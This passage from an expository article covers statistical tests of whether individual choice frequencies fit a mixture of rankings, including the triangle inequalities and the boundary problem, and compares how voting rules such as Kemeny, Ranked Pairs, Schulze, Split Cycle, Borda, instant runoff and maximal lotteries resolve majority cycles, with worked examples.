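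The second adviser is the opposite case, with frequencies that satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but lie outside the polytope. Neither condition implies the other. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, compared how much of the space of possible frequencies each condition allows:

| Options | Weak stochastic transitivity | Polytope | Both |
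|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 67% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 38% | 25% | 20% |
| 5 | 12% | 5% | 3% |

The first column of percentages gives the fraction of tournaments that are rankings, such as 120 of the 1,024 on five alternatives. With five alternatives, frequencies picked at random violate at least one triangle inequality about 95% of the time, although the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden had suggested that a mixture of rankings would be hard to reject.

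Weak stochastic transitivity is also a poor test for people who are indifferent. Someone who picks at random between three equally attractive gambles has a true choice frequency of 1/2 on every pair. The three observed majorities are then independent coin tosses, and with an odd number of trials per pair they form a cycle a quarter of the time. The true frequencies are at the centre of the polytope, so the polytope test is much less likely to misclassify this person as intransitive.

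### Sampling error near a boundary

With only 20 choices per pair, a person's observed frequencies can fall outside the polytope even if their true choice probabilities lie inside. The test therefore finds the point in the polytope that makes the observed choices most likely, and compares their likelihood there with their likelihood at the observed frequencies. The statistic G² is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the second likelihood to the first. It is zero when the observed frequencies lie in the polytope, so no test is necessary in that case.

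G² follows a chi-squared distribution in many standard tests, but not when the true point is on the boundary of a polytope. If the true point is in the middle of a facet, sampling error moves the observed point inward about half the time, which gives a G² of zero. The other half of the time, G² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The correct p-value is therefore half the usual one. Where several facets meet, the observed point can violate any combination of them, so G² follows a mixture of chi-squared distributions with different degrees of freedom. The proportions of the mixture depend on the angles between the facets, and Clintin Davis-Stober published a method for calculating these proportions in 2009.

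By Dridi's theorem, the triangle inequalities and range conditions describe the whole polytope for five options. Observed frequencies always satisfy the range conditions, so Regenwetter and colleagues tested the choices of Tversky's eight participants against the 20 triangle inequalities. Six participants had frequencies outside the polytope, but the violation was statistically significant for only one (p = 0.01).

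Counting violated inequalities would have been misleading. One participant violated six, with a p-value of 0.34, while another violated only one, with a p-value of 0.20. A single large violation can be stronger evidence against the polytope than several small ones, which can easily arise by chance.

Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already corrected the boundary problem for weak stochastic transitivity in 1985. After their correction, only one of Tversky's violations remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

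### Eighteen people and three sets of gambles

Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 18 undergraduates, whom they did not screen. They used three sets of five gambles. One set was Tversky's, with the prizes adjusted for inflation. Another had cash prizes and equal expected values of $8.80, which made the trade-offs harder. The third offered prizes such as about 40 movie rentals or 15 sandwiches. Each participant chose 20 times between every pair in each set. Including practice rounds and distractors, each participant made 818 choices and played one of them for real at the end.

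| Gambles | Participants outside the polytope | Significantly outside |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky's, updated | 4 of 18 | 1 |
| Equal expected values | 8 of 18 | 1 |
| Goods instead of cash | 6 of 18 | 0 |

By this count, 36 of the 54 data sets lie inside the polytope, although the article's text gives the number as 23. Two of the 54 tests found significant violations, which is no more than chance would produce at the 5% level. But both violations came from the same person, so real inconsistency in that participant's choices would explain them at least as well.

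The 2010 paper tested weak stochastic transitivity on the same data and found three significant violations, all by people whose choices fit the polytope. Each may be a Condorcet cycle within one person's preferences, though chance alone would also produce about three violations. The person who violated the polytope with Tversky's gambles satisfied weak stochastic transitivity perfectly.

Most older data also fall inside the polytope. Of 107 data sets that pooled choices from many people, 12 lay outside it, four of them significantly. In an experiment on gray jays, however, the choices of four of the 12 birds fell significantly outside it. The small number of human participants studied in comparable detail doesn't explain this difference.

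To see whether the test could detect violations, Regenwetter and colleagues picked 1,000 random points outside the polytope and simulated an experiment at each. The test rejected the polytope in 76.6% of cases, and none of the simulated data sets landed inside it by chance. This shows good power against an arbitrary alternative, but it is weaker evidence of power against particular theories of intransitive choice, whose predictions may lie close to the polytope or even inside it.

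### Birnbaum's objections

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for intransitive preferences is weak, but objected that the polytope test ignores which choices a person makes together. Suppose someone goes through three pairs 100 times. In 66 rounds they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 they reverse all three choices. Every round is a cycle, yet each of the three frequencies is 66%, and their sum of 1.98 satisfies the triangle inequality. The test would not detect these cycles however many trials were run. A person could even pass while making the same cycle half the time, if they ranked the options ACB, BAC or CBA the rest of the time.

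Whole patterns of choices would show whether a person's preferences are transitive, but five options allow 1,024 patterns, and nearly all of them would never appear in 20 rounds. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore used how often each option was chosen over each other option, which reduced the number of unknowns from 1,023 to 10. They conceded that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data. But they argued that the polytope allows so few combinations of frequencies that a good fit is already notable, and that a rival model should have to make equally restrictive predictions. This is a reasonable argument for preferring the transitive model, but it can't show that any particular person's preferences are transitive.

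Birnbaum also questioned the assumption that every choice is an independent draw from an unchanging mixture of rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues had placed other gambles between related choices to make this assumption plausible, but had not tested it. Birnbaum found that 15 of their 18 participants made more similar choices in rounds close together in time than in rounds far apart. If timing made no difference, a result this lopsided would have a probability of 0.004.

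If a transitive person's preferences drift in this way, their average choice frequencies still come from a mixture of rankings, and so stay in the polytope, as long as every pair comes up evenly throughout the session. But the sampling error no longer matches the test's assumptions, so the p-values become less reliable.

In Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, a person's preferences may be cyclic but stay fixed within a round, and the person sometimes chooses the wrong option by mistake. Asking about the same pair twice in a round reveals the error rate e, because the answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If 18% of repeated choices differ, the error rate is 10%. Birnbaum fitted this model to 327 people who had made each of ten choices twice. The model fitted the answers for every pair, whereas the assumption that repeated answers are independent failed for all ten. This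 is weaker evidence against applying the polytope test to one person at a time than against applying it to pooled answers, because differences between people make repeated answers agree more often in the pooled data even if each person chooses independently.

Errors can also make a person with transitive preferences fail the test. Suppose the second adviser always prefers A to B to C, but errs 10% of the time between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. This produces the same impossible frequencies. With a fixed ranking, the frequencies stay inside the polytope only if the error rate between the best and worst options is no larger than the other two error rates combined. Regenwetter and colleagues were reluctant to explain variable choices as errors, because someone who chooses each option about half the time would need an error rate close to 50%.

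One participant in their experiment came close to Tversky's predicted pattern, taking the bigger prize 80%, 85% and 90% of the time across three neighbouring pairs, but the safer gamble 80% of the time when the two gambles were three steps apart. These four frequencies sum to 3.35, and the polytope allows at most 3, but the full test gave a p-value of about 0.1. Birnbaum found the complete four-way cycle in 12 of the participant's 20 rounds. If the choices were independent and came from a mixture of rankings, the chance of the cycle in any one round would be at most (3/4)⁴, or 31.6%, which would make 12 or more cycles very unlikely (p = 0.008). But with 18 participants and five ways to pick four gambles from five, there were many chances to find such a result, so even this case is uncertain.

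Birnbaum doubted that Tversky's rule was the cause. In an earlier experiment, 95% of people preferred a gamble that paid $4.25 with probability 5% and $3.25 otherwise to one that paid $7.25 with probability 5% and $1.25 otherwise. When the probability of the larger amount rose to 95% in both gambles, only 7% still preferred the first. People who compare gambles one feature at a time would ignore a probability that both gambles share. *Risky decision making* also notes that recent attempts to replicate Tversky's intransitive pattern failed.

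Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, defend a different rival model, in which people compare two gambles feature by feature and add up the differences. The model predicts transitive or intransitive preferences, depending on its parameters. It fits most individual data from six replications of Tversky's task very well, including data from many people who violate weak stochastic transitivity. A mixture of rankings can also produce such violations, so a good fit alone does not show that those people were intransitive.

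### Tests beyond five options

Allowing people to say they are indifferent makes the test more realistic but the geometry much harder. Doignon and Rexhep report that allowing ties in the rankings raises the number of facets for five options from 40 to 75,843. Davis-Stober and colleagues note that the first test of the model with ties used only five options because nobody fully understood the polytope for more.

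Yuichi Kitamura and Jörg Stoye's test, in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016), works directly with the rankings, so it doesn't require a list of facets. Computation is still an obstacle, because deciding membership is NP-hard. Chang and colleagues developed faster algorithms that made tests with 25 options practical. In data from an experiment on choice overload, which also included choices from larger sets, they found that the evidence against a mixture of rankings was usually stronger with all the options than with random selections of 12 options plus the default.

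Bootstrapping, a common way to estimate sampling error, fails at the edges and vertices of a polytope. If the true point is on the boundary but the observed point is slightly inside, the bootstrap samples scatter around the observed point, and their distances to the polytope are too small. More data does not help, because the gap between the true and observed points shrinks only as fast as the sampling error does.

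Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, instead uses a numerical delta method, which measures how the distance to the polytope changes when the observed point moves by a small step. The step shrinks more slowly than the sampling error as the data grow. The resulting test is valid wherever the true point lies.

Si applied the polytope test to pooled choices, including some from an experiment on snacks. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. If everyone shared one scale of values and chose more consistently when the gap in value was larger, the last figure would be at least 84%. One explanation is that KitKat and Fruit Snacks are hard to compare. But the frequencies around the cycle (84%, 58% and 39%) sum to 1.81, below the polytope's limit of 2, so a population with different fixed rankings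 can also explain them. In this experiment and another on judging images, Si found that differences between people explained the data better than difficult comparisons did.

Language models allow a test without sampling error, because researchers can read off the probability of each answer. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven kinds of violation, such as disloyalty and physical harm. They repeated this at six levels of severity and with each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. Weak stochastic transitivity held in 36 sets, but only 13 lay in the polytope. Near a vertex, a small deviation is enough to put a set outside the polytope. For example, if a model always chooses A over B and B over C, its choices lie outside the polytope if it ever chooses C over A.

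When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed. The average for Google's Gemini lay in the polytope even though none of its 12 sets did. Averaging points on different sides of a convex solid can give a point inside it, so pooled choices can look like a mixture of rankings even when none of the separate sets do.

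## How aggregation rules resolve a cycle

Electing any alternative in a cycle overrules a majority, and voting rules differ in which majority they overrule. In the 11-voter example (5 ABC, 4 BCA, 2 CAB), A beats B by 3 votes, B beats C by 7 and C beats A by 1. Most rules elect A, whose only defeat is by one vote, but the Borda count elects B.

### Kemeny's rule

In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed choosing the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots. Each pair of alternatives that a voter orders differently from the ranking counts as one disagreement.

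| Ranking | Disagreements on A and B | On B and C | On A and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| BCA | 7 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| BAC | 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| CAB | 4 | 9 | 5 | 18 |
| ACB | 4 | 9 | 6 | 19 |
| CBA | 7 | 9 | 5 | 21 |

The ranking ABC has the fewest disagreements with the voters, so A wins under Kemeny's rule. Eleven voters and three pairs make 33 comparisons, and each comparison either agrees or disagrees with a given ranking. Minimising disagreements is therefore the same as maximising agreements. Kawashima and Sukegawa (2026) use this equivalence in *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* to show that Kemeny's rule is a special case of the linear ordering problem.

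On the linear ordering polytope, let x, y and z be 1 if a ranking agrees with A over B, B over C and C over A respectively, and 0 if it does not. The number of disagreements is then

22 − (3x + 7y + z),

so Kemeny's rule maximises the linear function 3x + 7y + z, whose coefficients are the margins. Over the whole cube, the maximum would be 11, at the corner (1, 1, 1), which is the cycle. The triangle inequality cuts that corner off. The best remaining vertex is ABC, at (1, 1, 0), where the function equals 10.

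### Young's likelihood argument

Young justified Kemeny's rule with Condorcet's idea that voters are judges trying to find the truth. Suppose there is a correct ranking, and each voter judges each pair independently and is right with probability q, which is above 1/2. If a ranking with d disagreements is the correct one, the probability of the 33 observed judgements is

q^(33−d) × (1 − q)^d.

The observed votes are most probable under the ranking with the smallest d, so the Kemeny ranking is the maximum likelihood estimate. With q = 0.6, the votes are (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 times as probable if the correct ranking is ABC as if it is BCA.

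If a voter judges each pair of candidates independently, the judgements can form a cycle, which a ranked ballot can't record. But allowing only consistent ballots changes their probabilities by the same factor whichever ranking is correct, so the estimate of the correct ranking stays the same.

The top alternative in the most probable ranking may not be the one most likely to be best. Suppose all six rankings are equally likely before the vote. The probability that A is best is the sum of the probabilities of ABC and ACB, which have 12 and 19 disagreements. The probability that B is best is the sum for BAC and BCA, which have 15 and 14. With q = 0.6, A is best with probability 55% and B with probability 39%, but if q is below about 54.4%, B is more likely to be best. Young recognised this and pointed out that the Borda winner is the best guess when voters are barely more reliable than a coin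 toss.

The likelihood argument is therefore stronger for choosing a whole ranking than for choosing a winner. It also does not support using Kemeny's rule when voters disagree only because they want different things, since there is then no correct ranking to estimate.

### Electing the alternative with the smallest defeat

A Condorcet rule elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, notes that many Condorcet rules give the same result for three candidates if no two of them tie. In a cycle, they all elect the candidate who loses by the smallest margin, which was also Condorcet's choice. A loses by 1, B by 3 and C by 7, so minimax, Ranked Pairs, Schulze's rule and Split Cycle all elect A.

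Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two alternatives that treats voters alike, treats alternatives alike and responds to every change of vote. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) adds further conditions and proves that minimax is the only rule for three alternatives that meets them all.

A rule can measure a defeat by its margin or by the number of votes for the winning side. Both measures put the defeats in the same order when every voter ranks all the candidates, but the orders can differ when voters leave candidates off their ballots. In the Minneapolis cycle, Arab lost to Worlobah by 19 votes, the smallest margin of the three, so minimax on margins elects Arab. But 4,056 voters preferred Worlobah to Arab, while 3,708 preferred Gordon to Worlobah, so minimax on winning votes elects Worlobah. *Characterizations of voting rules based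 on majority margins* (2025) uses this election as an example of the difference.

### Why the Borda count chooses B

B has 13 Borda points, A has 12 and C has 8. Zwicker's split of each margin into a cyclic part and a remainder explains why Borda disagrees with the other rules. The cyclic part here is 11/3 for each pair, and the remainder is two thirds of the difference between the two Borda scores. For A over B, the remainder is (2/3)(12 − 13) = −2/3, so A beats B only because the cyclic part adds 11/3. The Borda count uses only the remainders, which put B slightly ahead of A.

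Suppose another 12 voters arrive, four each with the rankings ACB, CBA and BAC. This group ranks every alternative first, second and last equally often, so it adds the same number of Borda points to each, and B still wins the Borda count. But the group also has a cycle in the opposite direction, with margins of 4. Among all 23 voters, B beats A by 1 and C by 3, so B is the Condorcet winner, and every Condorcet rule that elected A now elects B.

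Donald Saari, a mathematician who defends the Borda count, argues that such a group is tied and should not affect the result. Supporters of Condorcet rules can reply that the group is not neutral between A and B, since eight of its 12 members prefer B. They disagree about whether a voter's ranking of C should count as evidence about A and B, as it does under the Borda count but not under majority voting on pairs.

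Harrison-Trainor uses the same split for any n. The remainder for one alternative over another is the difference between the sums of their margins, divided by n. If the cyclic part is zero, ranking the alternatives by Borda score agrees with every majority, so the Borda count and every Condorcet rule elect the same alternative.

### Four alternatives, three different winners

With four alternatives, cycles can overlap, and there is more than one way to discard weak majorities. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, gives an example with 30 voters, of whom 3 rank ACDB, 9 BACD, 8 CDAB, 5 DABC and 5 DBCA. From largest to smallest, the margins are:

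| Majority | D over B | C over D | B over C | D over A | A over C | A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The arrows form three cycles: D beats B beats C beats D, D beats A beats C beats D, and D beats A beats B beats C beats D.

- For minimax, find each alternative's largest defeat, then elect the alternative for which it is smallest. The largest defeats are 6 for A, 12 for B, 8 for C and 10 for D, so A wins.
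- For Ranked Pairs, go through the majorities from largest to smallest and accept each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. D over B and C over D are accepted first, which rules out B over C. D over A comes next and rules out A over C. The last majority, A over B, is consistent with the others. The ranking is CDAB, so C wins.
- For Schulze's rule, look for chains of victories from one alternative to another. A chain is as strong as its smallest margin. X defeats Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain back. From C to A, the strongest chain runs through D and has strength 6, against 4 in return. C also defeats B by 10 to 8 and D by 10 to 8, so C wins.
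- For Split Cycle, find the smallest margin in every cycle and delete all these majorities at once. This removes B over C, A over C and A over B. Nobody now defeats C, so C wins.
- For Kemeny's rule, add up the margins that each ranking reverses, and choose the smallest total. DABC reverses only C over D, which costs 10. CDAB reverses B over C and A over C, which costs 12. No other ranking costs less than 10, so D wins.

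Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule agree here, but they disagree in an example from Aazami and Bray's *p-Orderings* (2025). A beats C by 11, C beats D by 9, D beats A by 7, B beats C by 5, B beats D by 3 and A beats B by 1. Ranked Pairs accepts the first two majorities and therefore rejects D over A. It then accepts the other three, including A over B, and the ranking is ABCD. Under Schulze's rule, B wins because it has a chain of strength 5 to A, through C and D, while A's strongest chain to B has strength 1. Split Cycle deletes D over A and A over B, leaving A and B as joint winners.

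| Rule | 11 voters | Schulze's example | Aazami and Bray's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | A | D | A |
| Ranked Pairs | A | C | A |
| Schulze | A | C | B |
| Split Cycle | A | C | A and B |
| Minimax | A | A | B |
| Borda | B | D | B |

*Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* (2025) points out that minimax, Ranked Pairs, Schulze's rule and Split Cycle need only the order of the margins. Kemeny's rule and the Borda count also depend on their sizes. If D beat B by 16 and C beat D by 14 in Schulze's example, the margins would stay in the same order, but the Kemeny winner would change from D to C. The majorities that DABC contradicts would have margins totalling 14, while the total for CDAB would still be 12.

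For public elections, Holliday proposes electing the candidate with the most pairwise wins and breaking ties in favour of the smallest loss. In Schulze's example, A and D have two wins each, and A is elected because it loses by 6 and D loses by 10. In Aazami and Bray's example, B is elected. Holliday's rule is easier to explain than chains of victories, and with four candidates, at least one always loses no more than one pairwise contest.

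### From Slater to Ranked Pairs

In Schulze's example, Kemeny's rule reverses one large majority, while Ranked Pairs reverses two smaller ones. Aazami and Bray put both rules into one family by raising every reversed margin to a power p above zero and choosing the ranking with the smallest total.

One family of rules chooses the ranking that minimizes the sum of the reversed majority margins, each raised to a power p. When p is 1, this is Kemeny's rule. As p approaches zero, every reversed majority adds about 1 to the sum regardless of its size, which leads to Slater's rule, which reverses as few majorities as possible. When p is large, the largest reversed margin dominates the sum, so the chosen ranking may reverse many small majorities to avoid reversing a large one. Aazami and Bray prove that this ranking is the result of Ranked Pairs once p is large enough, provided that no margin is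 zero and no two are equal. How large p must be depends on the election.

In Schulze's example, DABC has a penalty of 10ᵖ and CDAB has a penalty of 8ᵖ + 4ᵖ. DABC has the smaller penalty when p = 1 (10 against 12), but CDAB does when p = 2 (80 against 100). The winner changes from D to C as p rises past about 1.42. In the 11-voter example, ABC is best for every p above zero, but Slater's rule leaves a tie between ABC, BCA and CAB because each reverses one majority.

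Aazami and Bray also prove that if larger margins never count for less, and multiplying every margin by the same number never changes the result, then the only continuous way to weight margins is to raise them to a power p. Choosing between the three rules therefore means choosing p. Young's argument favours p = 1, because the log-likelihood is a sum of margins when judgements are independent.

### The Smith set

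The Smith set is the smallest group of alternatives in which every member beats every alternative outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. In the three examples above, the Smith set contains every alternative, so it doesn't narrow the choice.

Requiring the winner to come from the Smith set excludes some bad choices. Harrison-Trainor gives an example in which C beats A by 11, B beats C by 9 and A beats B by 7, while A, B and C beat D by 3, 1 and 5. The Smith set is A, B and C. D loses to everyone but never by more than 5, so minimax elects D. If every voter reversed their ranking, D would beat everyone and minimax would elect D again, making the same alternative both best and worst. Ranked Pairs, Schulze's rule, Split Cycle and Kemeny's rule all elect B in the original example.

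Schulze presents his rule as a small change to minimax that avoids these failures. In a million random tests for each number of alternatives, the two rules agreed more than 90% of the time, and 99.6% of the time with 200 alternatives. Every other pair of rules in the comparison, which included Ranked Pairs, agreed at most about 16% of the time with 200 alternatives. But agreeing with minimax is good only if minimax usually gives the right answer, and few elections have 200 candidates.

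### Results with ties

Kemeny's rule always puts the whole Smith set above the other alternatives, but this may do little to narrow down the ranking if some pairs tie. When two voters rank ABC, one BCA and one CAB, A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C, so the Smith set contains all three alternatives. Kawashima and Sukegawa describe a stronger result by Ando and colleagues. If one alternative beats another and no chain of victories leads from the second back to the first, every Kemeny ranking puts the first above the second. In the example, this applies to A over B and B over C, so ABC is the only Kemeny ranking.

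Kawashima and Sukegawa extend this to elections in which both the ballots and the final ranking can contain ties. For each pair of candidates, a ballot adds a penalty of 2 if it orders them opposite to the final ranking, 1 if only one of the two has them tied, and 0 if the ballot and ranking agree. If no ballot contains a tie, a final ranking with ties never has a lower total penalty than the best strict ranking. For any tied group, some strict order and its reverse have the same average penalty as the tie, so at least one of them does no worse.

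When voters report ties, tying two alternatives can be better than ranking one above the other. If four voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to A and four consider them equal, ranking A above B has a penalty of 8, while tying them has a penalty of 6. Kawashima and Sukegawa prove that the result about chains still holds if the arrows also take reported ties into account. They also prove that some best ranking ties a whole group of alternatives if the majorities and ties link the group together and the number of reported ties for each pair in it is at least that pair's margin.

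### Instant runoff

Instant runoff eliminates C first in the 11-voter example because C has only two first-place votes. Both of those ballots transfer to A, which then beats B 7 to 4. The method doesn't use the head-to-head results between C and the other candidates, so the cycle never appears in the count.

A rule that ignores pairwise comparisons and eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places can eliminate a Condorcet winner. In Condorcet's opening example, 23 voters rank the candidates ACB, 19 BCA, 16 CBA and 2 CAB. C is the Condorcet winner but has the fewest first places, so C is eliminated first, and B then beats A by 35 to 25.

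The best argument for instant runoff is that ranking a second choice can't hurt a voter's favourite, because lower choices count only after the higher ones are eliminated. Under the Borda count or a Condorcet rule, ranking a second choice can hurt the favourite, so voters have a reason to rank only one candidate. Holliday mentions a compromise that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and uses instant runoff otherwise.

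### Choosing by lottery

A maximal lottery gives each alternative a probability of winning such that no alternative beats the lottery on average. Sprumont cites Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984) for the idea. In a three-way cycle, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. For the 11 voters, this gives A a probability of 7/11, B 1/11 and C 3/11. To check that no alternative beats the lottery, we average each one's margins against the possible winners:

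- A: 3 × 1/11 − 1 × 3/11 = 0
- B: 7 × 3/11 − 3 × 7/11 = 0
- C: 1 × 7/11 − 7 × 1/11 = 0

If there is a Condorcet winner, it wins with certainty. In Schulze's example, A wins with probability 1/2, C with probability 3/10 and D with probability 1/5, and B cannot win.

Choosing at random is easiest to justify when there are three voters, who rank the alternatives ABC, BCA and CAB. The three alternatives are in the same position, so any rule that picks one for certain must favour a particular voter or alternative. Sprumont says people usually regard randomness as a "necessary evil" for breaking such ties, but argues that it can also protect minorities. For example, if 60% of voters prefer A to B, B might deserve a 40% chance of being chosen.

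Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice gives minorities this kind of protection. Among the 11 voters, A would win with probability 5/11, B with 4/11 and C with 2/11. But a random ballot can elect a minority's favourite even when another candidate is the Condorcet winner, whereas a maximal lottery always elects the Condorcet winner. Another rule that Sprumont discusses makes each candidate's chance of winning proportional to its Borda score. It elects B a third of the time even if every voter ranks A first, B second and C third.

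Felix Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig proved in 2016 that maximal lotteries are the only rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, resists clones and satisfies reinforcement.

The lottery is open to serious objections, however. C is three times as likely to win as B, although nine of the 11 voters prefer B to C. Whichever alternative wins, a majority still prefers another one. More support can also reduce an alternative's chances. If we add a BAC voter and a CAB voter, the margins stay the same because their rankings are opposite, and C's probability is still 3/11. If the BAC voter then moves C above A, C's probability falls to 3/13.

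A small change in the votes can also greatly change a maximal lottery's probabilities. On the Minneapolis margins, the lottery would give Worlobah a 71% chance, Arab 23% and Gordon 6%. The ten-voter switch that would have made Arab the Condorcet winner would have raised Arab's chance from 23% to 100%. Minimax on margins elects Arab in both cases. Cycles are rare in public elections, so the lottery's theoretical advantages would seldom matter, but voters would have to trust the draw whenever one took place.

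### What each rule gives up

A rule is independent of clones if replacing one alternative with several that every voter ranks next to each other can't help or harm the other alternatives. It satisfies participation if voters never get a worse result by voting than by abstaining. It satisfies reinforcement if two groups that would choose the same result separately also choose it together.

| Rule | Independent of clones | Participation | Reinforcement | Fast to compute | Best argument for it |
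|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | no | no | yes, for rankings | no | Most probable ranking if voters are independent judges |
| Ranked Pairs | yes | no | no | yes, without tied margins | Stronger majorities contradict every majority it rejects |
| Schulze | yes | no | no | yes | Corrects minimax's main failures with little change |
| Split Cycle | yes | for first choices | no | yes | New supporters can't knock out their favourite |
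| Minimax | no | for first choices | no | yes | Its winner needs the fewest new supporters to beat everyone |
| Borda | no | yes | yes | yes | Uses every position on every ballot |
| Instant runoff | yes | for first choices | no | yes, without ties | Lower choices can't hurt a favourite |
| Maximal lottery | yes | in a weaker form | yes | yes | No alternative beats it on average |

Clones can change the outcome of real votes. Schulze describes a 1969 Canadian referendum on the name of a new city, in which "Thunder Bay" won with 15,870 votes, ahead of "Lakehead" with 15,302 and "The Lakehead" with 8,377. Independence of clones matters especially in referendums, because it is easier to write several similar proposals than to find several similar candidates.

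In the 11-voter example, four clones of C are enough to change the Kemeny winner from A to B, because ABC now reverses four majorities of 1, one for each clone, while BCA still reverses only A's majority of 3 over B. A single clone of A changes the Borda winner from B to A. If every voter ranks the clone just below A, A gains 11 points and B gains only 4, so A beats B by 23 points to 17.

Minimax can even elect a candidate who loses to every other candidate. Suppose nine voters prefer A to D by 5 to 4, and B and C then enter as clones of A, so that every voter ranks A, B and C next to each other. If three voters rank the clones ABC, three BCA and three CAB, each clone loses to another by 6 to 3. D loses to each clone by only 5 to 4, so minimax elects D because its worst defeat is the smallest.

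Instant runoff fails the participation criterion in Condorcet's opening example. If six of the 23 ACB voters stay at home, A has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and C then beats B by 35 to 19. By staying at home, the six voters elect C, their second choice, instead of B, their last choice, who wins if they vote.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet rule that always picks a single winner violates participation when there are at least four alternatives and enough voters. Under a weaker requirement, positive involvement, adding voters who rank the winner first can't make it lose. *Split Cycle* (2020) proves that Split Cycle meets this requirement and notes that Schulze's rule and Ranked Pairs do not.

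To see how Schulze's rule fails, suppose two ABCD voters join an election with these margins:

| Majority | A over D | D over C | C over A | D over B | B over C | A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 13 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| After | 15 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Before the two new voters join, A's strongest chain to B runs through D and has strength 5, while B's strongest chain to A runs through C and has strength 3. A also defeats C and D, so A wins. After they join, A's strongest chain to B has strength 3 and B's strongest chain to A has strength 5, so B wins, although both new voters ranked A first. Under Split Cycle, A goes from sole winner to joint winner with B. Split Cycle therefore protects A from losing, but it produces more ties, which another method must break. Harrison-Trainor showed that with four or more alternatives, the probability that Split Cycle leaves several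 winners does not approach zero as a random electorate grows.

The 12 voters who joined the original 11 illustrate reinforcement. Their margins are symmetric, so a rule that depends only on margins and treats the alternatives alike must produce a three-way tie. The 11 voters elect A under every Condorcet rule in the table that picks a winner for certain. A is therefore a winner in both groups, but B is the Condorcet winner when they vote together. This does not violate reinforcement for rankings, which Kemeny's rule satisfies, because the groups here have no best ranking in common. Under that rule, the 11 choose ABC, and the 12 produce a tie between ACB, CBA and BAC. Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no other neutral rule combines this form of reinforcement with the Condorcet principle.

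Maximal lotteries avoid the conflict differently. The only maximal lottery for the 12 voters gives each alternative a probability of 1/3. This differs from the lottery selected for the 11 voters, so reinforcement does not restrict the combined result.

Kemeny's rule is hard to compute because the linear ordering problem is NP-hard. The rule is easy to compute with one or two voters, but researchers proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard with four. In *Kemeny is NP-hard for 7 Voters*, Peters (2016) proved the same for seven by showing that seven voters can produce a family of tournaments on which the problem was already known to be hard. Adding two voters with opposite rankings leaves the margins unchanged, so the problem is also hard for every larger odd number of voters. Peters left the cases of three and five voters open.

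Computing time matters more for long lists, such as search results, than for elections. Ten candidates have only about 3.6 million rankings, which a computer can check quickly. Schulze's rule takes time proportional to the cube of the number of alternatives. Ranked Pairs is also fast when no margins tie. When some do, deciding whether a given alternative could win under some way of breaking the ties is NP-complete, as *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* (2025) notes.
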